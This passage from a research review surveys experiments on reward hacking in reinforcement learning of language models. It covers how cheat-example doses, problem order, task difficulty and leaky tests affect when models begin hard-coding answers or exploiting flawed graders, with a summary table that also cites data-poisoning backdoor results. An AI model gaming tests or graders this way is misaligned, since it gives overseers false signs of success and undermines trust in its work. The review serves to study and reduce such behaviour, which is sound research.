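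A low rate of cheating before RL doesn't guarantee that frequent cheating will start late, either. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) examined 325 RL runs of two Qwen3 models on LeetCode problems with known exploits and recorded the first step at which at least half the attempts were cheats. Some models that cheated more before RL took longer to reach that point than models that had cheated less. This doesn't contradict Prime Intellect's result, because Prime Intellect compared different words in the same model under the same training settings.

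The order of the problems also affected how soon cheating became dominant. Deng and colleagues used a simulator to choose four orderings, and cheating took 96.6% longer on average to become dominant with these than with four standard ones. Starting with easy problems led to earlier cheating than many other orders, perhaps because it grouped the hard problems together at a time when honest solutions were rare. More attempts at each problem also tended to speed up cheating, because they made the model more likely to find an exploit.

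Cheating also seemed to spread more from some problems than from others. In one environment, the influential cheats were often clear cases of hard-coding, although ordinary mistakes that happened to pass the visible tests were more common. Two mixes with the same share of leaky problems could therefore produce different hack rates, depending on which leaky problems they contain.

Easier problems can lower the final hack rate as well as delay cheating. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) extended their runs on easy coding problems from 400 to 800 steps. The hack rate hardly changed, so the models weren't simply taking longer to reach the higher rate seen on harder problems.

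Prime Intellect found that cheating became common sooner when the official task was very hard or very easy for the model. With the hidden word "silver", this took 38 steps when the task was almost impossible, 47 when the model could already do it perfectly, and 58 to 77 when the model could keep improving at it. Very easy tasks probably didn't protect the model here because the hidden word earned a bonus even after a perfect answer, whereas in most coding environments a cheat earns no more than an honest pass.

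### The published doses together

Ward and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on data in which half the examples were cheats. When they removed a fifth of the cheats, the share fell only to about 44%, and the model still cheated on more than about 5% of unfamiliar tasks. When they removed all the cheats, the model cheated on less than about 5%. EleutherAI fine-tuned models on 371 examples covering 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on 13 other kinds. Without a prompt to look for exploits, GPT-OSS 20b used them in about 25% of cases and Qwen3-32B in under 5%.

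The table brings together the doses and results from the experiments above. Percentages in the results column are hack rates unless it says otherwise.

| Source | Model | What varied | Result at each dose | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khalifa and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Share of cheats in about 15,600 examples before RL | 0%: near zero; 1.2%: 85–96% | Countdown-Code |
| Khalifa and colleagues | Other models | Same | 1.2%: 80–90% at peak for Qwen3-8B, under 20% for Llama3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, near zero for Llama3.1-8B | Countdown-Code |
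| Khalifa and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B | Share of cheats in 2,000 examples before RL | 5%, 10% and 20%: about 80% | Countdown-Code |
| Khalifa and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | Same | 5%: 19%; 10% and 20%: 45–52% | Countdown-Code |
| Khalifa and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Same | 5%: 40%; 10% and 20%: 45–52% | Countdown-Code |
| Ward and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | Share of cheating episodes in fine-tuning | 0%: under about 5%; 44% and 50%: higher | 99 unfamiliar command-line tasks |
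| EleutherAI | GPT-OSS 20b and Qwen3-32B | One dose of 371 exploit examples | About 25% for GPT-OSS; under 5% for Qwen | 13 unfamiliar kinds of exploit |
| Souly and colleagues | 600 million to 13 billion parameters | Amount of clean data around 250 poisoned documents | Similar effect at every size | Backdoors |
| Li and colleagues | Transformer with 101,706 parameters | Share of problems that accept the same wrong answer | GRPO: down 10 points at 1/64, level at about 27%, up 66 points at 100% | Training problems |
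| Egashira and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B | How often "python" earns undeserved reward | 50%: word not exploited; 80%: slow learning; 100%: accuracy collapses | Decimal arithmetic |
| Egashira and colleagues | Same | Share of steps with the flawed grader ("python") | 50%: no collapse; 90%: slower collapse; 100%: collapse | Decimal arithmetic |
| Ward and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Share of leaky puzzles, with clean ones labelled | 50%: honest performance preserved; 100%: two of three runs collapse | Countdown-Code |
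| Prime Intellect | Llama 3.2-1B | Starting frequency of the rewarded word | Steps to reach 50%: over 100 from 0.16%, 45 from 0.31%, 44 from 0.47%, 18 from 1.56%, 11 from 7.81%, 0 from 83.59% | Story writing |

No developer appears to have published a curve like this for a frontier-scale run. In every RL experiment in the table that used a full language model, the exploit earned reward in at least half of the puzzles, steps or opportunities. Only Li and colleagues tested much lower shares, using a model small enough that they could calculate the probability of every possible answer. Anthropic flagged over 10% of its production mix for defects of all kinds, and Xiaomi confirmed hacks in under 2% of episodes, so the exploitable share of a frontier mix could well be far below those tested in full language models.
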